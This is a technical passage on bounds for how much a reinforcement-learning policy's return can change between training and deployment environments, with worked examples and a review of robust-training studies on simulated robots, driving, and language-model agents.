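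Robust training doesn't avoid this problem, because someone has to choose the size of the uncertainty set. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train against all kernels within a KL divergence ε of the training kernel. But ε is an input to their algorithm, and we can't tell from training whether the real environment lies inside the set. For the set to include a rise in the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02, ε has to be at least 0.0039.

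Someone who has to assume a distance can at least work out how large it may be before the guarantee becomes too weak. If the certificate is C and the client needs a return of at least r, solving Lobel and Parr's bound for the distance gives

δ = (1−γ)/γ × y/(1−y), where y = (1−γ)(C − r).

For the machine's certificate of 50.25 and a required return of 40, δ is 0.00115. The guaranteed return is at least 40 as long as no more than about one transition in 870 goes differently from training, whatever the state and action. An engineer who knows the client's site may be able to judge whether that is plausible, and can start checking it when the first transitions arrive.

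## Where the bounds are loose, and what other distances offer

A guarantee that covers one changed transition in 870 doesn't help a robot whose every transition changes slightly. Suppose a sled runs on a rail, x metres from its target, with x between 0 and 1, and earns 1 − x per step. In training, its controller halves the distance at every step. The client's rail has slightly more friction, so the sled always stops a millimetre farther out, at x/2 + 0.001. The next position is certain on each rail and always differs between the two, so the total variation distance is 1 in every state. At γ = 0.99, even Lobel and Parr's bound then allows a loss of 99 out of a maximum return of 100. Starting 1 metre away, the sled earns 98.02 in training and 97.82 on the client's rail.

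### Counting how far the next state moves

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance you have to move probability to turn one into the other. For the sled it is 0.001 metres. If every move counted as a distance of 1, whatever its length, the same calculation would give total variation.

A transport distance stays informative when two distributions don't overlap, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for its popularity. But someone has to choose how to measure the distance between individual points. For a robot arm, that includes deciding how many degrees of joint rotation count as much as a centimetre of position, and the bound depends on that choice.

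Engineers can measure an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance directly by starting both systems in the same state, giving them the same command and averaging how far apart they end up. *IDEA* (2026), on transferring controllers for groups of robots, uses the fact that any way of pairing the two next states gives an average distance at least as large as the Wasserstein distance.

To get from distance to return, suppose the policy's value changes by at most ℓ per metre. Moving probability by an average of W metres then changes the expected value of the next state by at most ℓW. Putting this limit into the exact formula for the gap gives

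|J_P(π) − J_Q(π)| ≤ γℓ/(1−γ) × the average of W over the visited state-action pairs.

As in the exact formula, the visits and the values must come from different environments. *SPiDR* (2025), which proves this bound for safety costs, averages over runs in the simulators, so its ℓ describes the value function of the real system. An evaluator who knows only the training values needs either the average over evaluation runs or a limit on W that holds at every pair.

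The sled's value in training is 100 − 1.98x, so ℓ = 1.98 and the bound is 99 × 1.98 × 0.001 = 0.196, which is exactly the true loss. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that a bound of this type is tight when the reward is linear and the transitions are linear and deterministic.

### What the smoothness assumption requires

A limit on ℓ usually comes from two other limits. Suppose the reward changes by at most c per metre, and two starting points x metres apart lead to next-state distributions at most kx apart. Then ℓ can be no more than c + γkℓ, and if γk is below 1,

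ℓ ≤ c / (1 − γk).

Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, make the same assumptions, including γk < 1. They study optimal values, where it is enough for the environment to respond smoothly to each fixed action. But for a given policy, k has to describe the environment under that policy, and a policy that switches abruptly between actions can make k very large.

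The table applies the bound to a millimetre of displacement, with c = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Factor k per step | Limit on the slope of the value, ℓ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.196 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 1.02 | None | None |

With k = 1.02, a small displacement grows by 2 per cent per step, faster than discounting shrinks its effect. A pole with no controller to balance it behaves like this. A good controller can bring k below 1, but then the guarantee depends on how well the controller works in states that may not have appeared in training.

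The bound also fails at a cliff edge. If a robot's value drops from 100 to 0 within a millimetre, ℓ is 100,000 per metre and the bound for a millimetre of displacement is 9,900, the same as the classical bound at a total variation distance of 1. If the value jumps, no finite ℓ exists. Total-variation bounds don't assume smoothness, so they remain valid there, though they may be loose.

Averaging over several simulators doesn't necessarily bring training closer to reality. *PolySim* (2025), which trains humanoid robots in a mixture of simulators, proves that the mixture has a smaller Wasserstein bound than any single simulator, but the proof assumes that the mixture is closer to the real robot. If one simulator stops the sled a millimetre short of its real position and another stops it a millimetre past, an equal mixture still puts all the probability a millimetre from the real position. For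 any state-action pair where the real next state is certain, the mixture's distance from reality is the average of its simulators' distances, so it can't be closer than the best simulator for that pair. A mixture can help if different simulators are best at different pairs.

### Perturbing transitions during training

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, use transport costs to train a robust policy. Their uncertainty set contains every kernel whose next-state distribution is within a transport cost of ε from the nominal one. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler set, it can include kernels that lead to states the nominal kernel never reaches.

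Their main theorem replaces the search over kernels with a search over changes to sampled next states. For each transition from the training environment, an adversary may move the next state somewhere worse, as long as the average cost of its moves stays within ε. For the sled, with ε set to one millimetre, the adversary moves every next position one millimetre farther from the target. The robust value from 1 metre away is 97.82, exactly the return on the client's rail. A total-variation set must have a radius of 1 to contain that rail, and its robust value is 0.

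This replacement works only if the worst case moves each sampled state to a single new state. That condition fails for the machine that nominally never breaks. To reach a failure probability of 0.01, the adversary would have to break the machine in one of every hundred identical samples, but a fixed function of the sample breaks it either always or never. Breaking it always would exceed the budget, so the function must never break it, and the perturbed calculation would give 100 instead of the true robust value, 50.25. A randomised perturbation would avoid the problem.

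In practice, one neural network learns perturbations that lower the expected reward, and another learns perturbations that raise the expected safety cost. The algorithm collects transitions without disturbing the agent, then alters the recorded next states. It uses the altered states only to estimate robust values, which guide the policy update.

Queeney and colleagues measure each change as a percentage of the coordinate's movement and allow about 2 per cent on average, which is about a centimetre if the sled moves half a metre. The adversary can't move a coordinate that doesn't move in training, so this set would not protect a sled against a sideways push.

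The method was tested on five simulated control tasks with a safety limit, in environments with altered physical parameters. Its policies met the limit in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the same algorithm without perturbations, and earned 6 per cent more reward on average. Domain randomisation met the limit in 76 per cent of cases when it varied the parameter that changed in the tests, but only 55 per cent when it varied a different one. Training with an adversary that interfered with the agent's actions met the limit in 88 per cent of cases, but it earned less reward than the method and made training more dangerous.

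However, the method doesn't produce a certificate. If the network fails to find the worst perturbation, the estimated robust value will be too high. Also, nobody knows whether the client's environment lies within the 2 per cent.

### Differences that do not affect the return

Total variation also counts changes that don't affect the return, like the television static described earlier. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the distance is 1 but every policy earns the same return in both environments. Wasserstein distance also counts these changes if the distance between states includes the irrelevant part of the state.

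The remedy is to compare the expected value of the next state:

d_V(P,Q) = max over s and a of | Σ [P(s'|s,a) − Q(s'|s,a)] V_P(s') |.

d_V is the largest absolute value of the one-step term in the exact formula, so the difference in return is at most γ/(1−γ) × d_V. Zhou and colleagues note that d_V is at most ℓ times the Wasserstein distance.

The value function is needed here because the effect of a change depends on how much reward the policy can collect afterwards. If a robot is sent to a different room, its return is unchanged if it can collect as much reward there, but it loses almost all of that return if the room has a pit. Comparing the transition kernels alone can't distinguish these cases.

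In exchange, the evaluator needs far less data. Estimating a whole next-state distribution to within 0.01 took up to 2.9 million samples at one state-action pair with 1,001 possible next states. By Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded quantities, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate the average of V to within 1 per cent of its range, however many next states there are. The evaluator has to fix V before looking at the samples.

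But V is specific to one policy, one reward and one discount factor, so a client who retrains the policy has to redo the comparison. A vendor who discloses only a certificate has not disclosed V. The comparison also has to include the state-action pairs that the policy reaches only in evaluation, as with the pit in corridor B.

Zhou and colleagues consider a policy that is optimal in training. They show that its return in evaluation falls short of the best possible return by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest difference in expected value, calculated with the best achievable values in training. If only the best values in evaluation are available, the bound has another factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. The training values are usually the ones a developer can compute, so a developer can often use the bound without the extra factor.

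How accurate the simulator's values must be depends on the decision. Suppose three actions succeed with probabilities 0.25, 0.2 and 0.75, but the simulator gives the second as 0.3. The simulator is accurate enough to justify replacing the first action with the third, which gains 0.5. But it also predicts that replacing the first with the second will gain 0.05, when that change actually loses 0.05. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept a change of policy only when its predicted gain exceeds a bound on the error in comparing the new policy with the old one.

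They also show how to measure that bound from past comparisons whose real outcome is known. With 99 past comparisons, the error in a new one exceeds the 95th smallest past error with probability at most 5 per cent, provided that the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. This guarantee limits mistakes among all proposed changes, not among the accepted ones, so if only one proposal in ten passes the test, up to half of the accepted changes could be harmful without breaking it.

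### Environments that forget

The machine that attains Lobel and Parr's bound never recovers from a breakdown. If someone could repair it, an early difference between two environments would eventually stop mattering.

To include this in the bound, let ω be the smallest probability mass shared by the next-state distributions from any two states, under the policy in one of the two environments. One step in that environment then multiplies the total-variation distance between two state distributions by at most 1−ω. This factor is Dobrushin's coefficient, a standard measure of how fast a random process stops depending on its starting state.

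Let e_t be the total variation distance between the state distributions in P and Q after t steps. Each step adds at most δ and shrinks what was already there:

e_{t+1} ≤ δ + (1−ω) e_t.

The distance therefore never exceeds δ/ω, however long the process runs. Discounting and adding up gives

|J_P(π) − J_Q(π)| ≤ γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γω)).

This is Lobel and Parr's bound with ω in place of δ in the denominator, so it is better whenever ω exceeds δ. The value of ω can come from either environment, and it is easier to calculate in the training environment.

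Suppose a crew repairs a broken machine with probability ρ per step, and the probability that a working machine fails in a step rises from 0.01 in training to 0.02 in evaluation. In training, the next-state distributions of a working machine and a broken one overlap by ω = ρ + 0.01 for the values of ρ below.

| Repair probability ρ | ω in training | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
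| 0 | 0.01 | 49.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Without forgetting, the bound would be 49.7 in every row. With a repair probability of 0.1, the guaranteed return is 91.7 − 8.3 = 83.3, close to the actual 84.6.

As γ approaches 1, the loss per step stays below δ/ω, so the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. Zhou and colleagues use a related condition, called minorisation, to bound long-run average cost without a horizon factor. Minorisation requires the next-state distribution for every state and action to include a fixed share ε of one common distribution, which means ω is at least ε for any policy.

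Some systems satisfy this by design, such as an agent whose session restarts from a fixed distribution with probability ε at every step. The restarts also multiply the distance between the two kernels by 1−ε, the factor given in *A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels*. With restarts at 5 per cent of steps and a kernel distance of 0.01 between restarts, the bound on the loss is 15.8 instead of 49.7.

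A deterministic system such as the sled has ω = 0, because two sleds that start in different places never reach exactly the same position, though they do get closer. *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023) offers this contraction as an alternative to minorisation, requiring the factor k in the Wasserstein condition to be below 1. With k = 0.5, the displacement on the client's rail never exceeds 0.001/(1 − 0.5) metres, or 2 millimetres.

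However, ω has to hold for every pair of states, including rare ones. A single state that the policy can't leave can make ω very small, as in the first row of the table. A similar problem arises when an agent can delete a customer's only copy of a file, because it can't undo the deletion. In a large building, two robots at opposite ends have no next position in common, so ω is 0 for a single step. The argument still works for longer blocks of steps if the robots' possible positions eventually overlap, but the kernel distance for a block of ten steps can be ten times as large as for one step.

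### Policies that learn which environment they are in

All the bounds for a fixed policy also hold for a policy with memory, since its history can count as part of the state. But they don't account for any benefit from the policy's response to a new environment.

Suppose a machine has two levers. In the first environment, the left lever keeps it running for the next step and the right lever stops it for that step. In the second, their effects are swapped, so the kernels are as far apart as possible. Over 100 steps, a policy that always pulls the left lever earns 100 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while choosing at random earns about 50 in both. A policy that remembers what happened after its first pull earns 100 in one and 99 in the other.

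*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies this advantage in general. The simulator picks one of M environments at random at the start of each training episode, and the agent does not observe which one. Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return. They measure how much less return this policy gets over H steps in the real environment than the best policy for that environment.

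The proof starts with a simple policy that tries to identify its environment and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy falls short of the best return by at most C in every environment. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. Shortfalls can't be negative, so its shortfall in any one of the M environments is at most MC.

How large C is depends on how easily the agent can tell the environments apart. If every two of them differ by at least some fixed amount at one or more state-action pairs, the shortfall grows only as about the cube of log H. If some are almost identical, the agent may never identify the right one, but mistaking one for the other also costs less. The shortfall is then at most of order

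D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D is a limit on how many steps it takes, on average, to travel from any state to any other by the best route. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long tasks. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can always do better than order √(DMH), so growth with the square root of H is unavoidable.

These results explain why memory helps, but the bounds are too loose to be useful for most tasks. Ignoring its unknown constant, the expression above is about 107,000 when D = 10, M = 10 and H = 10,000, which is more than ten times the largest possible return. With the same D and M, it falls below H only when H exceeds about 1.7 million steps.

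The theorems also assume that the real environment is one of the M in training, so a certificate for the training family would already cover it. The theorems add a comparison with the best available policy. For an infinite family, such as a continuous range of friction, it is enough that randomisation sometimes picks an environment close to the real one and that the policy's return changes smoothly between them. But the main term of the bound is then divided by the probability of picking such an environment, so it grows a thousandfold if this happens once in 1,000 episodes.

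A finite D means the agent can recover from any experiment. The overhaul button violates this assumption, because the agent can only find out what it does by pressing it, and in one environment pressing it ends the run. Chen and colleagues prove that without a limit on D, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

### Changes outside the transition kernel

Bounds based on kernel distance can also be too low. If the rewards or starting states change but the kernel doesn't, the distance is zero, so the bound on the loss is zero even though performance may drop.

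Lobel and Parr's bound can already allow for rewards that differ by up to ε_R, and different starting states need only one more factor. If the starting distributions are η apart in total variation, the two environments still share at least (1−η)(1−δ)^t of the probability after t steps, which gives

|J_P(π) − J_Q(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−η)(1−ε_R) / (1−γ(1−δ)).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 49.7 if nothing else changes. It rises to 52.3 if rewards change by up to 0.05, and to 57.0 if one machine in ten also arrives broken. If the client cares about something entirely different from what the vendor rewarded, ε_R can be 1, and the bound is then the full 100.

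Several of these changes can happen at once. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) considers robots that train on clean images and then face distracting backgrounds, slightly different dynamics and different starting states. The new images enlarge the state space, so Lyu, Wan and colleagues have to assume that the reward and the policy are well defined on the enlarged space.

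Total-variation bounds need the same assumption when new states appear. Suppose the web service starts to return an error code that didn't exist in the simulator. The distance counts the probability of the new code like any other difference, and the bound assumes the agent earns no reward after it. The bound holds only if the agent takes some action in response, even a useless one, and rewards can't fall below 0. If the agent responds by placing a duplicate order that costs 50, the loss can exceed any bound that assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

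Transitions in the evaluation environment may also depend on more than the current state, as when a machine wears out. Zhu and colleagues show that the classical type of bound still holds if the next-state distribution is within δ of the training kernel after every possible history. For example, δ = 0.01 covers a machine whose failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 over several years. If wear later raises it to 0.5, δ has to be 0.49 from the first day, unless the evaluator limits the guarantee to the machine's early years.

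## What experiments show, in control tasks and in language-model agents

To check a transfer bound directly, an experimenter measures the distance between the training and evaluation kernels, computes the penalty, and compares it with the return the policy loses. Awad and colleagues did this on Frozen Lake, where they knew the true kernel. None of the seven studies below makes this comparison, although five of them prove a theorem about transfer. For some of them, the published results are enough to estimate the penalty roughly.

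Total-variation bounds are awkward to apply to control tasks because a physics simulator usually produces a single next state for each state and action. Any change in mass or friction that changes this next state gives a total variation distance of 1, as with the sled.

### Average and worst-case return in simulated robots

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, wanted a policy to do well both on average and in its worst training environment. Their theorem connects the two. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, it becomes

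worst return ≥ average return − 2γ/(1−γ)² × average of ε(p).

Here ε(p) is the largest expected total variation distance, over the steps of a run, between the kernels of environment p and the worst environment, with states drawn from runs in the worst environment. If the policy is updated at the same time, the theorem subtracts a further penalty for the size of the update.

The result follows from applying the occupancy-weighted bound to the worst environment paired with each of the others, then averaging. As in the simulation lemma, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. When the machine's failure probability ranges from 0 to 0.01, the average return is 69.51 and the average distance from the worst machine is 0.005. The theorem then guarantees a worst return of at least −29.5, or 20.0 without the factor of 2. Averaging Lobel and Parr's bound over the machines gives 39.0, and the true worst return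 is 50.25.

Both sides of the inequality concern the training family, so the theorem gives no guarantee for unseen environments. Jiang and colleagues use the theorem to choose training environments. They score each environment by the policy's return there, minus a penalty for its distance from the worst environment, and train on those that score at least as high as the worst environment does. This is meant to keep environments that are close to the worst case or where the policy's return is high enough to make them worth learning from.

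With the theorem's own constant, this rule would train the policy on the worst environment alone. The occupancy-weighted bound implies that the return in any environment exceeds the worst return by at most half the penalty, so every environment with different dynamics along the policy's route scores below the worst one. Jiang and colleagues note that the theoretical coefficient would leave very few runs to learn from. They replace the whole penalty with the distance between the environments' physical parameters, multiplied by a tuned constant κ. They justify this by assuming that transition probabilities change at a limited rate with the parameters, which isn't true of a deterministic simulator.

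At each update, the practical algorithm samples 100 environments, runs the policy once in each and compares the scores with those of the worst tenth. Of the four fixed values of κ tried on a hopping robot, 5 gave the best average return and 60 gave the best worst-case return. In the main experiments, κ rose gradually during training. Jiang and colleagues prove that the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next, but the proof is for the original rule and assumes that the worst environment's return is similar before and after each update.

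The table gives the average return over the sampled environments, followed by the return in the worst tenth. One baseline is ordinary domain randomisation, and the other trains only on the worst tenth. Each result comes from four random seeds.

| Task | Jiang and colleagues | Domain randomisation | Worst tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,065 / 1,878 | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 |
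| Hopper | 2,257 / 2,048 | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,537 / 2,167 | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 |
| Pendulum | 929 / 351 | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 |
| Double pendulum | 9,185 / 5,137 | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 |
| Cartpole | 999 / 988 | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 |

The method had the best worst-case return in five of the six tasks but lost some average return on the walker and the half-cheetah. On the walker, training on the worst tenth alone left the smallest gap between average and worst-case return, at 144 compared with 187 for the method and 600 for domain randomisation. But training this way also gave by far the lowest returns, so the small gap was not a good reason to choose it.

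Jiang and colleagues then tested the policies outside the training range. The walker, for example, had trained with friction between 0.2 and 2.5 and was tested with friction between 0.05 and 0.2. Heatmaps of the returns show that their policies stayed usable over a wider range than the baselines did. All the policies got worse as friction fell, while unfamiliar body densities mattered much less. A distance between parameters doesn't reflect this difference unless each parameter is first scaled by its effect.

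### A safe radius without a number

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take the other approach described earlier, making the certified set large enough to contain the evaluation environments. An agent called the guide first learns to move around a simulated course without hitting hazards. It then protects a second agent, the student, which learns a task in an environment with unknown dynamics.

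Their theorem states that, for some radius δ, if the guide keeps its expected safety cost within the limit for every kernel within δ of the training kernel, it also does so in every target environment. The proof sets δ to the distance from the training kernel to the furthest target kernel, after removing information irrelevant to safety from the target's states. But the theorem doesn't specify how to measure the distance, and nobody can compute δ without knowing the targets.

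In practice, Zubia and colleagues disturb the guide's actions during training and assume that larger disturbances correspond to a larger δ. They then test each guide in 64 environments, which combine eight values of the robot's mass with eight of its friction, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The table covers guides trained with random action noise.

| Course | Cost limit | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, best noisy guide | Worst cost, least robust noisy guide |
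|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 2.3 | 873.5 |
| Five moving hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 91.3 | 842.8 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 536.9 | 89.7 | 859.0 |

Noise sometimes made a guide far more robust, but the simplest course was the only one where any guide stayed within the limit across the whole grid. More noise did not reliably help. On the hardest course, the best guide was trained with a noise weight of 0.12 and the least robust with 0.29. Zubia and colleagues caution that these figures come from one batch of guides and can't show which noise level is best. These are also only tests on a grid, so even the guide with a worst measured cost of 2.3 has no certificate.

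The theorem also covers only a guide acting alone. During the transfer, the student acts until it first incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over, possibly in a situation it never met in training. With the mass at 1.5 times normal and the friction at half, one robust guide's student began training with almost none of the excess cost of learning from scratch. Another guide, whose worst cost on the simplest course was only 3.2, gave its student an exceptionally poor start in the harshest environments. Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy of doing nothing is often safe everywhere but doesn't help a student learn.

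### Driving among adversarial vehicles

The driving theorem in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* does have a penalty that can be calculated. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is

√2 × γ/(1−γ)² × √KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model of ordinary traffic to the adversarial traffic, averaged over scenes. The method, called ADV-0, reports a divergence of 0.27 after two million training steps. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty at γ = 0.99 is about 7,300, or 73 times the largest possible return. Even without the unnecessary factor of 2 that this proof shares with others, the divergence would have to be below about 0.000002 for the penalty to be at most 10.

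Most of this excess comes from treating the traffic as if it were redrawn at every step. In ADV-0, a generator draws the other vehicles' trajectories once per scene, and they stay fixed as the scene plays out. The adversarial and ordinary traffic are therefore two distributions over scenes, and the average returns under them differ by at most their total variation distance times the range of returns. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.27 means the distance is at most 0.37. The penalty is then 37 out of 100, which is large but still informative. Like the original, this bound assumes that the reference model matches real traffic.

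The experiments used a driving simulator with traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The table averages results across six learning algorithms, with five seeds each. CAT is an earlier adversarial training method.

| Traffic in training | Return, recorded traffic | Return, ADV-0 traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, ADV-0 traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 42.9 | 36.8 | 20.9% | 37.4% |
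| Heuristic attacks | 42.8 | 39.1 | 20.1% | 33.1% |
| CAT | 46.5 | 40.7 | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 15.9% | 28.9% |

Training with ADV-0 gave the best results in both recorded and adversarial traffic, and also against three other kinds of attack. But these results hardly test the theorem, which limits how much worse a policy can do in real traffic than in adversarial traffic. Every policy did better in recorded traffic, where the return of the ADV-0 policies was 5.0 higher. The inequality would therefore have held without the penalty, as it will whenever the adversary makes traffic harder than real traffic.

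A harder test used dangerous recorded scenes, such as those where vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. When other vehicles reacted to the car, ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for CAT and 90 per cent for policies trained on recorded traffic alone. These scenes were also replayed in the simulator, so the results don't measure the gap between the simulator and real roads.

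The algorithm penalises the divergence instead of its square root because that makes the best adversary easier to compute. It therefore doesn't maximise the bound itself, and the paper describes the result as a practical substitute for improving the bound.

### Training on a wider range

A certificate carries over in full when the training family contains every evaluation environment, so we might expect transfer to improve when the training range is widened to cover the evaluation range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 simulated control tasks, using three algorithms that learn in very different ways: PPO; SAC, which reuses old experience; and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model.

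Policies were trained on five ranges of mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. One fixed set of 15 evaluation environments had values near normal. Another set of 15 had values further from normal, such as masses of 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times normal.

| Training range | Mass in training, relative to normal | Largest distance from a shifted mass to the training range |
|---|---|---|
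| Nominal | 1 | 0.30 |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0 |

Policies trained on the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat those trained on the narrow and moderate ranges, although the broad and extensive ranges cover all the shifted environments. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, narrow training transferred well to the shifted environments, all of which lay outside its range. In environments near the normal values, narrow randomisation often helped, and widening the range further could undo the gain. None of the three algorithms consistently outperformed the others.

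This doesn't contradict the transfer theorem, which compares a policy's evaluation return with its robust value in training. Widening the training family reduces the distance, but it also makes a high robust value harder to achieve and can make the policy too cautious, as with the machine's slow setting. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes learning harder and leaves less experience for each part of the range.

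The transfer results use only the best training run for each combination, so they show what a good run can achieve rather than typical performance. The study doesn't compute robust values or kernel distances, and in a deterministic simulator those distances could all be 1.

### When another language model is the environment

For a language-model agent, the environment may be a command line, a document store or another model. *Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model, the agent, to question a large one, its environment, over several turns and then answer the user. The goal was for an agent trained with one large model to work with others too.

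Their proof assumes that, for any prompt and any true answer to the user's question, the responses of the old and new large models are at most ε apart in total variation. If the agent's score lies between 0 and 1, swapping the models changes its expected score after T turns by at most

1 − (1−ε)^T ≤ Tε.

The sharper form, on the left, is the earlier bound for tasks that give a reward only at the end. In the real system, the large model also receives the earlier conversation as input, so ε has to hold for every possible history.

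Liu and colleagues also compare two agents. The agent that does better with the old model still does better with the new one if its lead exceeds 2Tε. The table uses the sharper form of the bound to give the required lead, assuming a distance of 1 per cent per step.

| Steps | Tε | 1 − (1−ε)^T | Lead needed to be sure of staying ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 10 points |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.182 | 36 points |
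| 50 | 0.50 | 0.395 | 79 points |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.634 | More than 100 points |

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of 50-step runs. After a shift of 1 per cent per step, the linear bound guarantees a success rate of at least 40 per cent, and the sharper bound guarantees at least 50.5 per cent. When two agents are compared over 50 steps, no lead is large enough for the linear bound to guarantee that the better one stays ahead.

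Two different language models are probably much further apart than 1 per cent. Total variation counts every difference in wording, so two models that always give the same answer in different sentences are at distance 1. The difference is still sizeable if only correctness counts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the two large models used in training, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, answered 63.3 and 50.8 per cent of questions correctly without the agent. Their probabilities of answering correctly therefore differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. Total variation is at least as large as the difference in the probability of any event, so ε is at least 0.125 if both models received the same prompts. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 questions, so several points of this difference could be chance.

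With ε = 0.125 and five turns, the agent would need a lead of 97 points for the theorem to guarantee that the lead survives with a different model. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent raised the average exact-match score on the six question-answering and mathematics datasets used in training from 34.9 for the large model alone to 44.0, a lead of 9.1 points. For the theorem to guarantee that this lead survives five turns with a different model, ε would have to be below about 0.009.

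Liu and colleagues tried the trained agent with six other large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. It generally helped, most with the weaker models and least in mathematics, where the models already did well. This is good evidence that the agent's skill transfers, but the bound can't explain the transfer at realistic distances. The experiment also compares each large model's scores with and without the agent, whereas the theorem compares one agent's scores with two different large models. If the new model is stronger, the agent's score may rise even though its prompts suit that model less well.

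### Questions in a new format

The coverage bound in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* limits the change in average reward to η times the range of the reward, where η is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions over prompt formats. The bound has no horizon term because a model's whole response to a question about an image counts as one action.

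The paper's stress test puts the benchmark questions into different templates. If a model is trained on a single template that doesn't appear in the test, η is 1, as the paper warns it can be, so the bound allows accuracy to fall by up to 100 percentage points. The table shows the actual changes in accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on seven benchmarks. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

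| Training method | Average change in accuracy | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.0 points | 2.4 points |
| GRPO, one template | −2.9 points | 6.7 points |
| GRPO, five templates | −1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| The paper's method, five templates | −0.1 points | 2.7 points |

The model without reinforcement learning lost no accuracy on average, so the sensitivity to templates seems to have come from the training. The two methods in the bottom rows used the same five templates, so they have the same η and the same bound. The bound therefore can't explain why one lost more accuracy than the other. The proposed method also adds a reward that separates wrong answers from wrongly formatted ones and an adversary that perturbs the prompt. Both may have helped, but the paper's ablation does not establish that either is needed beyond the five templates.

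A second bound in the same paper does depend on the policy. If the model's answers to two versions of a question differ by an average KL divergence of ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average difference in reward between the versions is at most √(ε/2). Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 percentage point therefore requires ε to be at most 0.0002. The training penalises a related divergence, measured word by word, but according to the paper this isn't a strict upper limit on the divergence in the bound. The guarantee also covers only the formats over which ε is averaged.

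### Changed command lines

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) changes how the environment works, whereas prompt templates change how a question looks. The agents carry out tasks by typing commands in a terminal. An automated pipeline called AGNI starts from a successful run, finds a condition that the run depended on, and changes the environment so that the condition no longer holds. For example, it may make a directory read-only if the agent saved files there during the successful run. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and the agent isn't told about the change.

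The pipeline keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt in two of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
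| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Average of seven models | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

The average drop was 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 26.0 on TB-Lite. A command that used to save a file and now always returns an error has a kernel distance of 1, so the uniform bound allows a drop of 100 points. Weighting the distance by how often the agent uses each command gives a more useful bound. The agent behaves the same way in both environments until it uses a command whose result has changed, so its success rate can fall by at most the probability that a run in the *original* environment uses such a command.

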